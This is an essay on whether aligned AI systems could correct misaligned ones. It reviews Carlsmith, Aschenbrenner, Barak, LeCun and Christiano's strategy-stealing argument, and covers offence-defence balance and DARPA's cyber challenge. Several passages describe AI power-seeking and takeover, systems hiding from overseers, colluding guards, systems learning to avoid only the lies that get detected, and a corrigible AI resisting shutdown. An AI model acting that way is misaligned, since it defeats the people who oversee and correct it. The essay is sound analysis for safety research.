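# Whether aligned AI systems could stop misaligned ones before the harm is done

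## The claim that aligned AI would stop misaligned AI, and the main reply

An aligned AI system tries to do what the people responsible for it intend. A misaligned system, which some writers call "unaligned", pursues aims that those people did not intend. Because the terms describe aims rather than results, an aligned system can still make mistakes, and a misaligned one can behave well for years if good behaviour serves its aims. Most of the worry in AI safety is about misaligned systems that are capable and seek power, meaning money, computing hardware or influence over people, since having more of these makes nearly any aim easier to reach.

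Developers do not yet know how to make an advanced AI system reliably aligned. Some people in the field think this matters less than it seems to, because there will be many AI systems and enough of them will be aligned to stop the ones that go wrong, much as police stop criminals and stronger countries contain rogue states. Others reply that harm can grow faster than the response to it, as with the ozone layer and the climate, where damage kept building up long after scientists understood it.

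*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joe Carlsmith, 2021) uses "correction" to describe people noticing that a misaligned system is seeking power in unintended ways and preventing it from getting that power. Slightly more broadly, correction is everything that stops a harmful process and repairs its effects. It involves four jobs. First, someone has to notice the harm and trace it to a source. Second, people with authority have to decide that it calls for a response, often with little evidence. Third, they, or systems working for them, have to act by revoking access, closing the security hole or switching off machines. Fourth, someone has to repair the effects, which includes finding copies of the system and restoring whatever it damaged. The response delay is the time from the first harmful act to the moment the correction takes effect. The point of no return is the size of the harm,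 or the date, beyond which nobody can undo it.

How hard it is to stop a misaligned system depends a lot on the case. In Carlsmith's easy example, a laboratory notices that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. In his hard example, a system has hacked its way onto an unknown number of computers around the world. He also imagines a system with so many back-up copies that people could destroy them all only by shutting down the internet or wrecking every existing computer. He contrasts such systems with nuclear contamination, which is also hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

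### The case for expecting correction

The most detailed statement of the hopeful view is in a referee's report, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021). Open Philanthropy, the grant-making foundation where Carlsmith worked, sent his draft to reviewers with a questionnaire in 2021. Aschenbrenner responded with a long set of objections, and Carlsmith wrote his replies between the paragraphs.

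Carlsmith writes about what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (scientific research, military or business strategy, persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would do for them. Aschenbrenner starts from the point that such a system would enter a society already made up of "depraved agents" (people, companies, nations) that competition keeps in check. He describes China as a very misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second largest military, and Amazon as having enormous power and aims that differ from those of humanity at large. Neither has taken over the world. He grants that he worries about China, but by default he expects similar mechanisms to hold back a misaligned AI.

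He expects the opposition to come from human-level language models and many capable narrow systems, including very advanced ones for cyber defence, which he thinks will exist well before APS systems. Full alignment may be hard, but he doubts that it will be very hard to tell one system to fight another by countering its disinformation, blocking its hacking, or defending against its robot army. He also finds it implausible that so many different kinds of system would go wrong in the same way. He adds that AI depends on computing hardware, which governments can reach by old-fashioned means. If a rogue system starts to wreak havoc, the US Navy can interdict chip shipments and missiles can destroy the data centres.

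Aschenbrenner thinks people would give the order to stop misaligned AI, because he finds modern societies far too cautious about new technology. He cites the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States halted the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over minuscule side effects while a new variant was spreading. No country ran human challenge trials in 2020, although these might have brought vaccines forward by six months or more. He concludes that disaster would require special circumstances, either "foom" (a sudden leap by a single system far beyond all others) or a deception that many systems keep up in parallel for years.

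Hardly any of this argument requires the guards to be aligned. Its examples of misaligned agents, China and Amazon, are restrained by other agents that are not especially good themselves. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a narrower claim that does depend on alignment. He argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence because the damage an agent can do depends on its relative power, not its absolute power. By the estimates he cites, North Korea has more than 50 bombs at least as strong as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and probably chemical and biological weapons as well. A country with those weapons might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but North Korea is a poor pariah state today because other countries are so much stronger.

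Barak measures intelligence, roughly, in units of computing power, and divides the total among attackers, defenders and neutral commercial uses. He argues that order holds at present because the resources that go into defence and policing dominate those of criminals, terrorists and rogue states. AI multiplies what a unit of resources can do for both sides, so order should survive as long as the defenders' share dominates. He admits that the multiplier may be larger for attackers. If a unit of computing power did three times as much for an attacker as for a defender, for example, defenders would need more than three times the attackers' stock. But he does not expect the multiplier to be infinite, and he thinks that very large attacks are disproportionately harder than small ones. Killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack, for instance, is much harder than killing the same number in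 many. He adds that aligned superintelligent systems, if they dominate, would discover dangerous technologies first and leave time to prepare.

A commenter under Barak's post disputed that last step. If superintelligent systems compress a century of technological progress into five years, the commenter argued, several of the resulting technologies will be very lethal, and the aligned systems must find a defence against every one of them with enough lead time. Barak answered that he was not promising a guarantee. He had in mind a lopsided balance, like that between the United States and North Korea, rather than the near-parity of the American and Russian nuclear arsenals. That clarification is fair, but it makes the argument depend on a very large margin and does not answer the point about lead time. The commenter pressed that point, replying that defence against an asteroid is possible in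 principle, but the people of 1825 could not have managed it in a few years however hard they tried.

Barak is more pessimistic about speed than his sixth thesis alone suggests. Commercial aviation took 50 years to cut its death rate per kilometre about a hundredfold, and he says AI does not have 50 years. He also cites MD5, an algorithm for checking that nobody has tampered with a file. Its weaknesses were public in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. He therefore wants developers to devote a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of computing power to safety at all times. He also ranks detection above prevention, because he thinks an alarm protects a house better than a lock does.

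Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, made the claim most bluntly while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. In January 2024, TIME asked him what would happen if a person who wanted to dominate others built that aim into an AI. He replied, "it's my good AI against your bad AI", and said that smarter, good AIs would take the bad ones down, just as police or armies do. He used a similar phrase on the Lex Fridman Podcast, "my smart AI police against your rogue AI" (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

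LeCun expects AI progress to be gradual, with many teams at work and breakthroughs spreading fast. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that others reproduced the Go-playing program AlphaGo within three months, without particularly detailed information about it. He therefore expects that nobody will get far ahead, and that bad people "are not going to have superior technology to the good people". If a hostile government built a propaganda system, he argues, each citizen's own AI assistant would be at least as smart as the attacker and would file its messages as spam. The TIME interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if AI models were freely available, as LeCun favours. LeCun replied that the police in most of the United States have that legal monopoly too, yet people can buy guns anywhere. When the interviewer asked whether that was going well,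 LeCun said he found guns a much bigger danger to Americans than AI, which did not answer the objection.

He has not changed his mind since. According to El Destape's *Está delirando*, in October 2026 he still had no worries about human extinction, and he blamed the year's incidents with autonomous agents on human failures of design, supervision and security. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. According to Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*, which draws on an interview he gave to Fortune, he said that the agents did exactly what people had asked of them and that the isolated test environments were leaky and horribly designed. Even if he is right and no machine rebelled, the attack is a problem for the idea of AI police, which also relies on people to design, supervise and secure systems properly, because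 one of the best-equipped laboratories in the world failed to do so.

### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith's main reply to Aschenbrenner is that the hopeful argument conflates two outcomes. In the first, a single misaligned system becomes much more capable than everyone else and takes over the world, which competition among many systems does make less likely. In the second, misaligned systems in general become much more capable than humans with their controllable tools, and humans as a whole lose power even though no single system has won. Competition among the systems does nothing to prevent this second outcome. He compares it to the situation of chimpanzees, who have lost control of their fate to humans even though no one human or institution rules the world and people constantly hold each other in check. He also gives a toy case in which several very powerful systems of similar strength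 each try to maximise clicks on a different website. These systems restrain one another, but no human institution can compete with any of them.

Carlsmith himself, in his report, calls the argument from the chimpanzee comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees played no part in the evolution of humans, whereas people will control much of the process that builds and empowers AI. But the comparison does answer the examples of China and Amazon. Both are made of people and need people to function, and the agents restraining them are also human. Rivalry among agents of one kind is poor evidence about what happens to a weaker kind that is not involved.

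The outcome therefore depends on whether humans stay competitive, and in his notes on Aschenbrenner's review Carlsmith describes two ways they might. The first is to build aligned APS systems that can compete with the misaligned ones. Carlsmith says this would be excellent, but if aligning a system makes it too expensive or too weak (the "alignment tax"), cautious developers will fall behind reckless ones. The second, if humans fail to build aligned APS systems, is to rely on other advantages, such as narrow AI tools, control of hardware, existing military strength, and misaligned systems they somehow induce to do useful work. To Carlsmith this looks like "a temporary fix if it works at all", since the most capable systems keep improving and it is not clear that those advantages keep pace. Most of Aschenbrenner's proposals are of this second kind, while Barak and LeCun envisage the first,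 with good systems outmatching bad ones.

He also argues that many systems could fail together for an obvious reason, which is that if nobody has worked out how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one builds a misaligned one. This would not require the systems to conspire, and he does not assume that they would unite against humans. Using one system to fight another is risky because a misaligned system will by hypothesis seize power given the right opportunity, and anyone who wants it to win has reason to give it more autonomy and resources. Cutting off hardware helps less than one would expect, because training takes the most computing power, and an existing system might pose a serious threat using a small share of the world's machines. The people who could cut it off may not be sure enough that anything is wrong, or may decide that interfering has too many drawbacks.

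Carlsmith suspects Aschenbrenner of assuming that people will reverse every seizure of power short of a world takeover. He does not share that assumption, and this is perhaps the most important reply on the question of delay. An AI might copy itself onto the internet and quietly make money there, or talk a corporation into doing its bidding. This, he writes, "may well not get corrected" and may join the long list of problems the world lives with. That could happen without anyone deciding to tolerate it, as long as it is never anyone's most urgent problem.

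### Climate change as a precedent

Many people hope that warning shots, early cases where a fairly weak AI system is caught lying to people or breaking out of a test environment, would alarm everyone in time. Carlsmith's report gives three reasons for doubt. First, recognising a problem doesn't solve it, and a quick remedy may only hide it. A system penalised for lying, for example, may learn to avoid only the lies that get detected. Second, more capable systems will give fewer warnings, because they can better predict what people will catch. Third, some developers will press on regardless, for profit or advantage, which puts pressure on the cautious ones to follow.

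He offers climate change as a precedent for the third reason. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. The problem reached the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, and more than 30 years later the problem was unsolved and still growing. He attributes this partly to the number of actors involved and partly to their incentives, since those who emit do not bear most of the harm. He also says the comparison may fail because harm from AI could be more immediate, more direct and easier to trace to a culprit, and the people who deploy a dangerous system could be among its early victims. As he uses it, the precedent shows that people can know about a danger and still not act, but it is not evidence of how quickly harm from AI would grow.

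Aschenbrenner accepts the precedent but rejects the conclusion Carlsmith draws from it. He finds damage from AI on the scale of climate change "quite plausible", and notes that a committed terrorist group could already do a great deal of harm without powerful AI. But he thinks people would then very likely stop the system from going on to take over the world. They tolerate a harm like climate change because it is not bad enough to make them act. When the Nazis threatened to conquer the world, other countries mobilised and stopped them. So if humans do let an AI take over, he expects its aims to be only slightly off, as with a system that maximises GDP and neglects the opera. Carlsmith disagrees with this too, because he thinks that in most of the worlds where humans lose power, they badly wanted to stop the process and could not.

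Both men put numbers on their views, which shows how far apart they were. Each figure in the table is the probability that an event happens by 2070, given that all the events above it have happened.

| Step | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 25% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 40% |
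| Misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 20% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% |
| All of the above | about 5% | about 0.5% |

Both men say their figures are guesses, and Carlsmith raised his total to over 10% in May 2022. They gave the same chance of trillion-dollar damage, but Carlsmith put the chance that it would then lead to a permanent loss of human power at 40%, and Aschenbrenner put it at 20%. These two figures describe slightly different events, because Aschenbrenner mostly counted only catastrophic losses of power. Even Carlsmith, who was more sceptical about correction, thought the damage would more likely than not stop short of a permanent loss of power. They disagree about how often correction fails and what makes it fail, and neither had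 measurements to settle the question.

### What the claim needs

The arguments on both sides together imply four conditions that must hold for aligned systems to stop misaligned ones before the harm is done.

- There has to be enough aligned capacity. Barak's equilibrium needs defenders who dominate, by a wide margin and lastingly. Whether a majority at the start stays a majority depends partly on what the researcher Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption: that whatever a misaligned AI can do to gain influence, an equally resourced group of humans with aligned AI can do too.
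- The defences have to work. Superior numbers are worth little against a technology that nobody knows how to counter, or one where each unit of attack takes a hundred units of defence to cancel.
- The guards have to act. They must not share the fault of the system they are guarding against, or side with it, and the people in charge must be willing to let them intervene, or to intervene themselves, before the evidence is complete.
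- Correction has to take effect before the point of no return. A strong and willing defender still fails if the harm grows faster than people can notice it, decide and respond. For a system that is copying itself from computer to computer, a shutdown that would have been enough in the first hour may be far too little a week later.

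## Whether a majority of aligned systems keeps its advantage

Barak's equilibrium depends on defenders holding most of the resources and keeping them. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives the best-known argument that a majority which starts ahead can stay ahead. He imagines that humans control 99% of the world's resources and a misaligned AI controls 1%, and asks whether the humans can expect to end up with about 99% of the influence over the long-run future. He thinks the answer is roughly yes, but he also lists eleven ways it could be no, which some readers found more convincing than his conclusion.

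### The argument from symmetry

Suppose the humans split into 99 groups, each holding 1% of the world's resources, and the misaligned AI holds the remaining 1%. Suppose also that each human group, with help from aligned AI, can gather influence as effectively as the misaligned AI can. Then no contender has an advantage, so each should expect 1% of the final total, and the human groups together should expect 99%.

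The strategy-stealing assumption is that each group can do as well as the AI. The name comes from game theory, where a player with the same moves available as an opponent can in principle play the opponent's best strategy. Christiano told a commenter that he imagined the aligned AI using the same procedure as the misaligned one to find good plans, rather than watching it and imitating it. The aligned AI would therefore find plans that work as well.

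The humans gather what Christiano calls "flexible influence", meaning influence that they can decide how to use later. Money is flexible in this sense, unlike a factory that can make only paperclips. He specifies flexible influence because people do not yet know what they want in the long run, while a misaligned AI may have a fixed aim from the start. Most plans for a distant aim begin with acquiring resources, though, and this step seems easy for an aligned AI to copy by making the same investments and paying the proceeds into a different bank account. Some plans even favour the majority, such as working mainly with others who share one's values, which is more effective when such others are common.

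The symmetry argument comes from Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each player picks an action, and the players then divide a total of 1 according to everyone's actions and possibly some unknown fact about the world. The game is symmetric if swapping two players' actions swaps their payoffs. Taylor proved that in such a game, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, provided it knows how its opponents choose their actions. Setting k = 100 gives the 99% result. In the proof, the coalition forms k − 1 teams, each as large as the opposing side, and each team picks its actions with the same probabilities as the opponents do. By symmetry, each team expects the same share as the opponents, so the opponents can expect at most 1/k.

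The guarantee is weaker for narrower majorities. In one game, five people each put a dollar on the table and choose red or blue, and those who chose the less popular colour divide the five dollars. Two of the players agree in advance to choose different colours. If the other three all choose the same colour, the pair wins all the money. If the three split two against one, each side has one winner and gets $2.50. The three players cannot get more than half, because one of them has no partner. A commenter under Taylor's post pointed out that the same can happen to coalitions of nearly two thirds. At 99 to 1 nobody is left over and the problem disappears, but "most AI systems are aligned" could easily mean that 60% are.

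Taylor saw another difficulty in applying her theorem. In the game, every player has the same list of actions, but in the real world the best way to gain resources depends on a player's location and what it already has. A group that wants to copy an opponent therefore has to copy how the opponent chooses a plan based on its circumstances, and she did not think it was obvious how to infer that from the opponent's behaviour.

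The theorem also concerns expected shares, and the same expected share can mean different kinds of harm. If the winner takes everything, an expected share of 99% for the aligned systems means a 1% chance that the misaligned AI ends up with the whole world. If everyone keeps a proportional share, the misaligned AI keeps its 1% and can use it as it likes. In both cases, the argument is about who holds influence in the end and doesn't address how much damage the misaligned AI does before then.

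No one in Taylor's game can move first, either. One commenter on Christiano's post compared the real situation to a duel, in which a gunfighter who discovers that the winning strategy is "shoot first" has usually discovered it too late. Another replied that the argument is about which strategies are available, not about copying them afterward, so the majority could also have chosen to strike first. That reply is correct as game theory, but the majority can only strike at an opponent it knows about, and a misaligned AI with 1% of the resources has a strong reason to hide from those with the other 99%.

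### Strategies that humans cannot copy

If developers can build smart AI but cannot align it, the argument fails at the start, and Christiano considers this its most important weakness. If every sufficiently smart AI ended up wanting to fill the universe with paperclips, for example, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who wants paperclips. A commenter agreed that humans who had solved alignment, held 99% of the resources and did not fight among themselves would probably keep what they had, but was puzzled about how the world would get there. In the scenarios the commenter usually worried about, people deploy AI without having solved alignment, and the misaligned systems get most of the resources. The 99% share is an assumption, and nothing in the argument supports it.

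Some of the other weaknesses remain even if alignment works perfectly, because humans have bodies that an opponent can attack. A misaligned AI could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people live on, which it may not need itself. Christiano adds that machines depend on complex infrastructure, so it is unclear which side is more fragile. He thinks that putting people into storage and reviving them after the danger has passed would work, but that most people would be very unhappy about it and it almost certainly won't be necessary.

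An attacker can also try to change what people want. If an aligned AI does whatever its user wants, the attacker can leave the user unharmed and change their mind instead. Users could protect themselves by talking to nobody except under tightly controlled conditions, but Christiano expects people to find this much harder to accept than physical isolation from danger. He also worries that some aims are easier to persuade people of than others. If "maximise the complexity of the universe" persuades more people than a subtle set of values does, people with the subtle values can't match it by using the same strategy. He thinks this vulnerability to persuasion matters more than physical fragility, because it is relevant before anyone has powerful AI.

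Threats are another case where being in the majority may not help. Suppose 99% of the agents in the world want X and 1% want Y, and the Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The X-agents cannot usefully make the same threat, because they would be risking the 99% they already hold to gain the other 1%. Christiano has no strong view on how serious this problem is, but he can imagine it being "a big deal".

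He is less worried about recklessness. An agent that doesn't care whether the world survives can use productive but dangerous technologies that a careful agent avoids. But he thinks causing extinction deliberately is much easier than causing it by accident, so he expects people who are trying to do it to be the greater danger. This may be a fair ranking of the risks, but the majority still has to stop reckless people as well as those who intend extinction.

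Finally, AI systems may be better than humans at cooperating. If their values are easy to write down, several of them can agree on an explicit compromise and pursue it together, whereas humans need institutions to govern anything they own jointly. A coalition of misaligned systems with 1% of the resources might then outperform each of the 99 human groups. Christiano expects this to be a small problem, because he thinks people already have tolerable ways of cooperating when they want flexible influence. The problem would be larger if the coalition included the AI systems that humans use as guards, which is the problem of collusion.

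### Spending, growth and the alignment tax

People also want things other than influence over the distant future, such as houses, holidays and medical care. Suppose humans spend only a tenth of their resources on the long run, while the misaligned AI spends everything it has. Humans then spend 9.9 units to the AI's 1, which gives the AI 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%, of the influence instead of 1%. If humans spent only a hundredth, the AI would have slightly more than half. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage and suggests that a majority might recover it, for example by taxing those who save. In the comments on his post, the computer engineer Wei Dai called this "too glib", because humanity could lose much of the future's potential value even if the loss happened only once.

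Still, a one-time loss is far less dangerous to a majority than a lasting difference in growth. The alignment tax, meaning what is given up to make a system aligned, could take either form. If humans start with 99 units of resources against 1 and a single setback destroys half of theirs, they still hold 49.5 units, or 98% of what remains. But the tax might recur, for example if aligned systems regularly wait for people to check their work or turn down profitable jobs that would harm someone. The misaligned systems' share would then keep growing.

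If the humans start with 99 units of resources and the misaligned AI with 1, and the AI's resources grow by 10% a month relative to theirs, the ratio of human to AI resources after n months is 99/1.1ⁿ. The two are level when 1.1ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 months. If the AI's relative advantage is 2% a month, it takes about 232 months, or a little over 19 years. The table shows how many months a misaligned minority takes to draw level from different starting shares.

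| Aligned share at the start | 2% a month faster | 10% a month faster | 25% a month faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 111 | 23 | 10 |
| 99% | 232 | 48 | 21 |
| 99.9% | 349 | 72 | 31 |

A larger majority delays parity only slightly. If misaligned AI grows 10% a month faster than aligned systems, raising the aligned majority from 99% to 99.9% cuts the misaligned share to a tenth of its size but delays parity by only two years. The difference in growth rates matters much more. Early growth is also misleading. At the same 10% difference, a misaligned share that starts at 1% does not reach 10% until just after the second year, then takes less than two more years to reach 50%.

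These figures are illustrative and assume a constant difference in growth, no interference from the majority, and resources that both sides can reinvest equally well. Christiano does not estimate the difference, and it could even favor aligned systems, since customers might prefer systems that do what they ask. In that case the misaligned share would shrink even without policing.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a game-theoretic model to examine the unfavourable case, in which AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread at the expense of those that keep fewer. In this case, alignment lasts only while something reliably sanctions the misaligned variants. Mohseni defines a sanction as any loss that a variant suffers for being misaligned, whether monitors catch it, its developer retires it or its customers leave. In the example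 above, sanctions would have to remove about 9% of the misaligned AI's resources every month just to cancel its 10% advantage. Lost customers could account for part of that, but only for misbehaviour that customers notice and dislike.

### Plans that people cannot follow

Wei Dai's main objection was that obedience might repeatedly put aligned AI at a disadvantage. Safety researchers often want AI to be "corrigible", which means roughly that it accepts correction and helps its users stay in control. Such an AI has to respect its users' wishes even when they are mistaken, for example because they do not understand a complicated plan. So if a misaligned AI finds a long and subtle route to power, an equally intelligent aligned AI might find the same route but be unable to take it, because its users do not see the point and would not approve. Dai thought it unjustified to treat strategy-stealing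 as the default without an account of how an AI could be both corrigible and competitive.

Christiano replied that Dai had too narrow an idea of what users would ask for. He had in mind instructions like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it", or simply an instruction to acquire flexible influence. A user can want these things without understanding the steps, whereas "start a car company" requires the user to know that cars are profitable. Christiano also expected developers to train the deployed AI on the judgements of an even smarter AI, which could judge as well as any misaligned system which resources are worth having. An AI that serves its users well will also change course if they can see that other agents are gathering more useful resources than it is.

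Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing on corrigible AI described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment or fixing a particular bug. He also gave the example of a chess game against a superhuman AI. A weak player can see that the opponent is taking better positions on the board, but knowing this doesn't help. The player's only remedy is to hand every move to their own AI that plays directly to win, and then the player is no longer making the decisions.

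Christiano answered that the AI should follow what its users would want on reflection, which may differ from what they would say if asked now. This removes the handicap, since the AI no longer has to wait until its users understand. But Dai argued that the AI might then resist a shutdown because it has concluded, rightly or wrongly, that its users would on reflection prefer it to keep running. Christiano accepted that an AI could reach such a conclusion and suggested that developers might want to enforce corrigibility anyway, for the sake of robustness. A majority that relies on aligned systems for protection can either review their plans and risk losing to opponents who review nothing, or trust the systems without being able to check their alignment by reading their plans.

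### Values that are a handicap

Carlsmith took the discussion further in *Can goodness compete?*, a talk he gave in San Francisco in July 2025. He separates the disadvantage of having to get an AI to pursue good values at all, which is what alignment researchers usually mean by an alignment tax, from the disadvantages of the values themselves. Even if technical alignment brought no disadvantage, someone who refuses to lie, won't use a strategy that causes great suffering, or stops to reflect before acting would still have fewer options than a rival without scruples.

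He illustrates the hopeful case with a utilitarian competing against an AI that wants paperclips. The two can behave identically until the end, when one makes happy minds and the other makes paperclips. In his troubling case, a "locust-like" agent wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. It might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Even the paperclip maximiser would consider that a waste, so it and the utilitarian could agree not to do it, but neither could make that agreement with the locust because it wants to burn resources.

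Carlsmith thinks many discussions of competition miss this distinction. In an arms race, all sides would prefer smaller arsenals, and better ways of making binding commitments could help them. He is fairly optimistic about problems of that kind. But when one side has an advantage because of what it values, there may be no deal that both sides prefer, and the remaining option is to prevent agents with such values from arising or becoming powerful. He finds this frightening too, because it could require enough central control to end in tyranny or stagnation. He tentatively concludes that the best futures would need a good deal of central control anyway.

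One questioner in Carlsmith's audience suggested that many of these asymmetries could also work against bad agents, and Carlsmith conceded that he was being "a little cheat-sy" in choosing whichever rival would beat good values. Real competition might never produce a locust. Another questioner argued that markets reward goodness because companies have to satisfy their customers. Carlsmith answered that markets satisfy customers in proportion to their money, so the result is only as good as the preferences of those who can pay. An online commenter later estimated a chance of perhaps 80% that defenders would have the advantage in space, in which case locusts could not take much from those who got there first.

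The talk is mainly about the very long run, and Carlsmith explicitly leaves the next hundred years open. But its examples of scruples apply much sooner. A misaligned system willing to steal computing power has a source of growth that a law-abiding one lacks.

### Stopping a minority without copying it

At the end of his post, Christiano argues that a large coalition of humans does not have to match the misaligned AI strategy for strategy, because "a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad". Most of the failures on his list involve strategies that humans cannot copy, and these failures matter less if humans can ban those strategies and enforce the ban.

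The great advantage of copying over stopping a rival is that each group can do it alone. Taylor's proof requires no cooperation between the teams, but stopping a rival usually requires it. If whichever of the 99 groups defeats the misaligned AI must share the AI's 1% equally with the rest, each group would gain about a hundredth of a percent of the world's resources, or roughly 1% of what it already holds. Counting only this gain, a group acting alone would be willing to spend about a hundredth of what the AI has, while all 99 acting together could justify spending as much as the AI's entire holdings. The fear of worse harm gives each group a stronger reason to act, but also a reason to hope that another will go first.

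The groups also have to stay on the same side. Christiano told Dai that he was particularly worried about people giving their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. An AI that offers good returns could shrink the majority this way without attacking anyone. To prevent this, the coalition would need a way to recognise such systems and some authority over its own members, who may see nothing wrong with the deal.

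Even a united majority must be able to punish a misaligned system severely enough to deter it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a superintelligence that can either trade with humans or steal from them. The outcome is good as long as a government can credibly punish theft. Once the superintelligence is far stronger than any government, it gains more by stealing than by trading. If it interacts with humans repeatedly, it may leave them something, but only to discourage them from leaving.

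Mohseni's model can be used to calculate how large the punishment must be. Suppose that AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands. In the model, humans then need a tenth of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI does not care about humans and no longer needs their labour or institutions, humans can bargain for more than a tenth only if a conflict would make the AI lose over a tenth of what it could produce with all resources. Mohseni assumes that this threshold becomes harder to reach as AI grows more capable, because the same damage is a smaller fraction of a larger output. The calculation treats all AI systems as a single party. With aligned systems on the human side, the damage that humans could threaten would presumably also grow as AI became more capable, which is the best reason for wanting a majority of aligned systems.

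When the coalition acts also matters. In the scenario where the misaligned AI grows 10% a month faster, a coalition that acts after one year faces an opponent with about 3% of the world's resources. After three years the opponent has about 24%, and some of the coalition's members may be doing business with it by then.

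## Whether defence can keep up with attack

Even if most AI systems are aligned, they can protect people only if they have enough resources to counter attacks by misaligned ones. The offence-defence balance measures how much a defender must spend to counter a given amount of spending on attack. Military scholars have often treated it as a fixed ratio. For example, if an attacker needs $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1, and the attacker should need $6 million to defeat a defender who has spent $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. This matters for AI because AI has much the same effect as extra spending, letting both sides search more code for weaknesses or fly more drones.

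People also use "offence-defence balance" to mean other things, such as how tempting it is to attack or how much damage an attack does. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several of these meanings and questions whether it is useful to ask which side the balance favours, since the goal is to push it towards defence either way. That is sensible advice for someone deciding which research to fund, but anyone who plans to rely on aligned systems for protection needs to know roughly where the balance lies and whether it differs between fields.

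### How the balance shifts as both sides spend more

A wall along half of a country's border is nearly useless because an attacker can walk round the end, so a complete wall is worth much more than twice as much. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that did not extend along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost. Germany attacked through the gap in 1940. If France and Germany had both spent twice as much, France would plausibly have done better.

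They expect the same pattern in many kinds of conflict. When both sides spend little, additional spending mostly helps the attacker, who can concentrate on gaps in the defence. Once the defender can cover nearly everything, further spending helps the defender.

The model for software concerns "zero days", flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The attacker finds a share a of them, and the defender finds and patches a share d. If the two searches are independent, the attacker is left with 100 × a × (1 − d) usable flaws. The table shows what happens when both sides are equally good at searching.

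| Share that each side finds | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the attacker can still use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 |
| 99% | 99 | about 1 |

When each side finds 10% of the flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the defender's work does little to hinder the attacker. At 50%, the defender finds five times as many flaws but is worse off. A tool that helps both sides equally starts to benefit the defender only above 50%. So whether better AI tools make software safer depends on how many of its flaws people can already find. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers seldom rediscover the flaws that defenders find. If he was right, software was then near the top of the table, where more searching by both sides helps the attacker.

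The bottom row is less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker may need only one flaw. If each side has an independent 99% chance of finding each of the 100 flaws, the chance that the attacker finds at least one that the defender misses is 63%. At 99.9% each, it drops to about 10%. Larger programs also have more flaws, and with 1,000 flaws the attacker would have about ten to use at 99%.

The formula assumes that programmers add no new flaws, that discoveries grow in proportion to effort, and that the two searches are independent. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that reasonable changes to these assumptions alter the numbers but not the basic pattern. If both sides use similar AI tools, for example, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender because the attacker gains nothing from a flaw that the defender has already closed. The model also treats a flaw as closed as soon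 as the defender finds it, but in practice someone has to write a patch, check that it doesn't break anything, and get everyone who runs the software to install it.

In some fields, more spending by both sides favours attack, however high the spending goes. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a standard model of missiles fired at a warship, in which the ship divides its interceptors evenly among the incoming missiles. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target and every missile that gets past hits the ship. If the ship fires one interceptor at each missile, on average 2 missiles out of 10 get through, or 20 out of 100, so a defender that keeps the same ratio of forces can still lose the ship as the numbers grow. Three interceptors per missile would let through fewer than one in 100, but the ship would need 300 of them to face 100 missiles, and that many in the air would probably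 get in each other's way.

### What AI has done for software defenders

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has run the largest test of whether AI can find and fix flaws without human help. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, systems from seven teams worked on their own for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). The organisers had planted 63 flaws in 48 tasks based on real open-source software, such as the network analyser Wireshark. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that the language models could not have seen them in training. A patch counted only if it removed the flaw and left the program working.

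Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%. Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C, the language of most operating systems and much other basic infrastructure.

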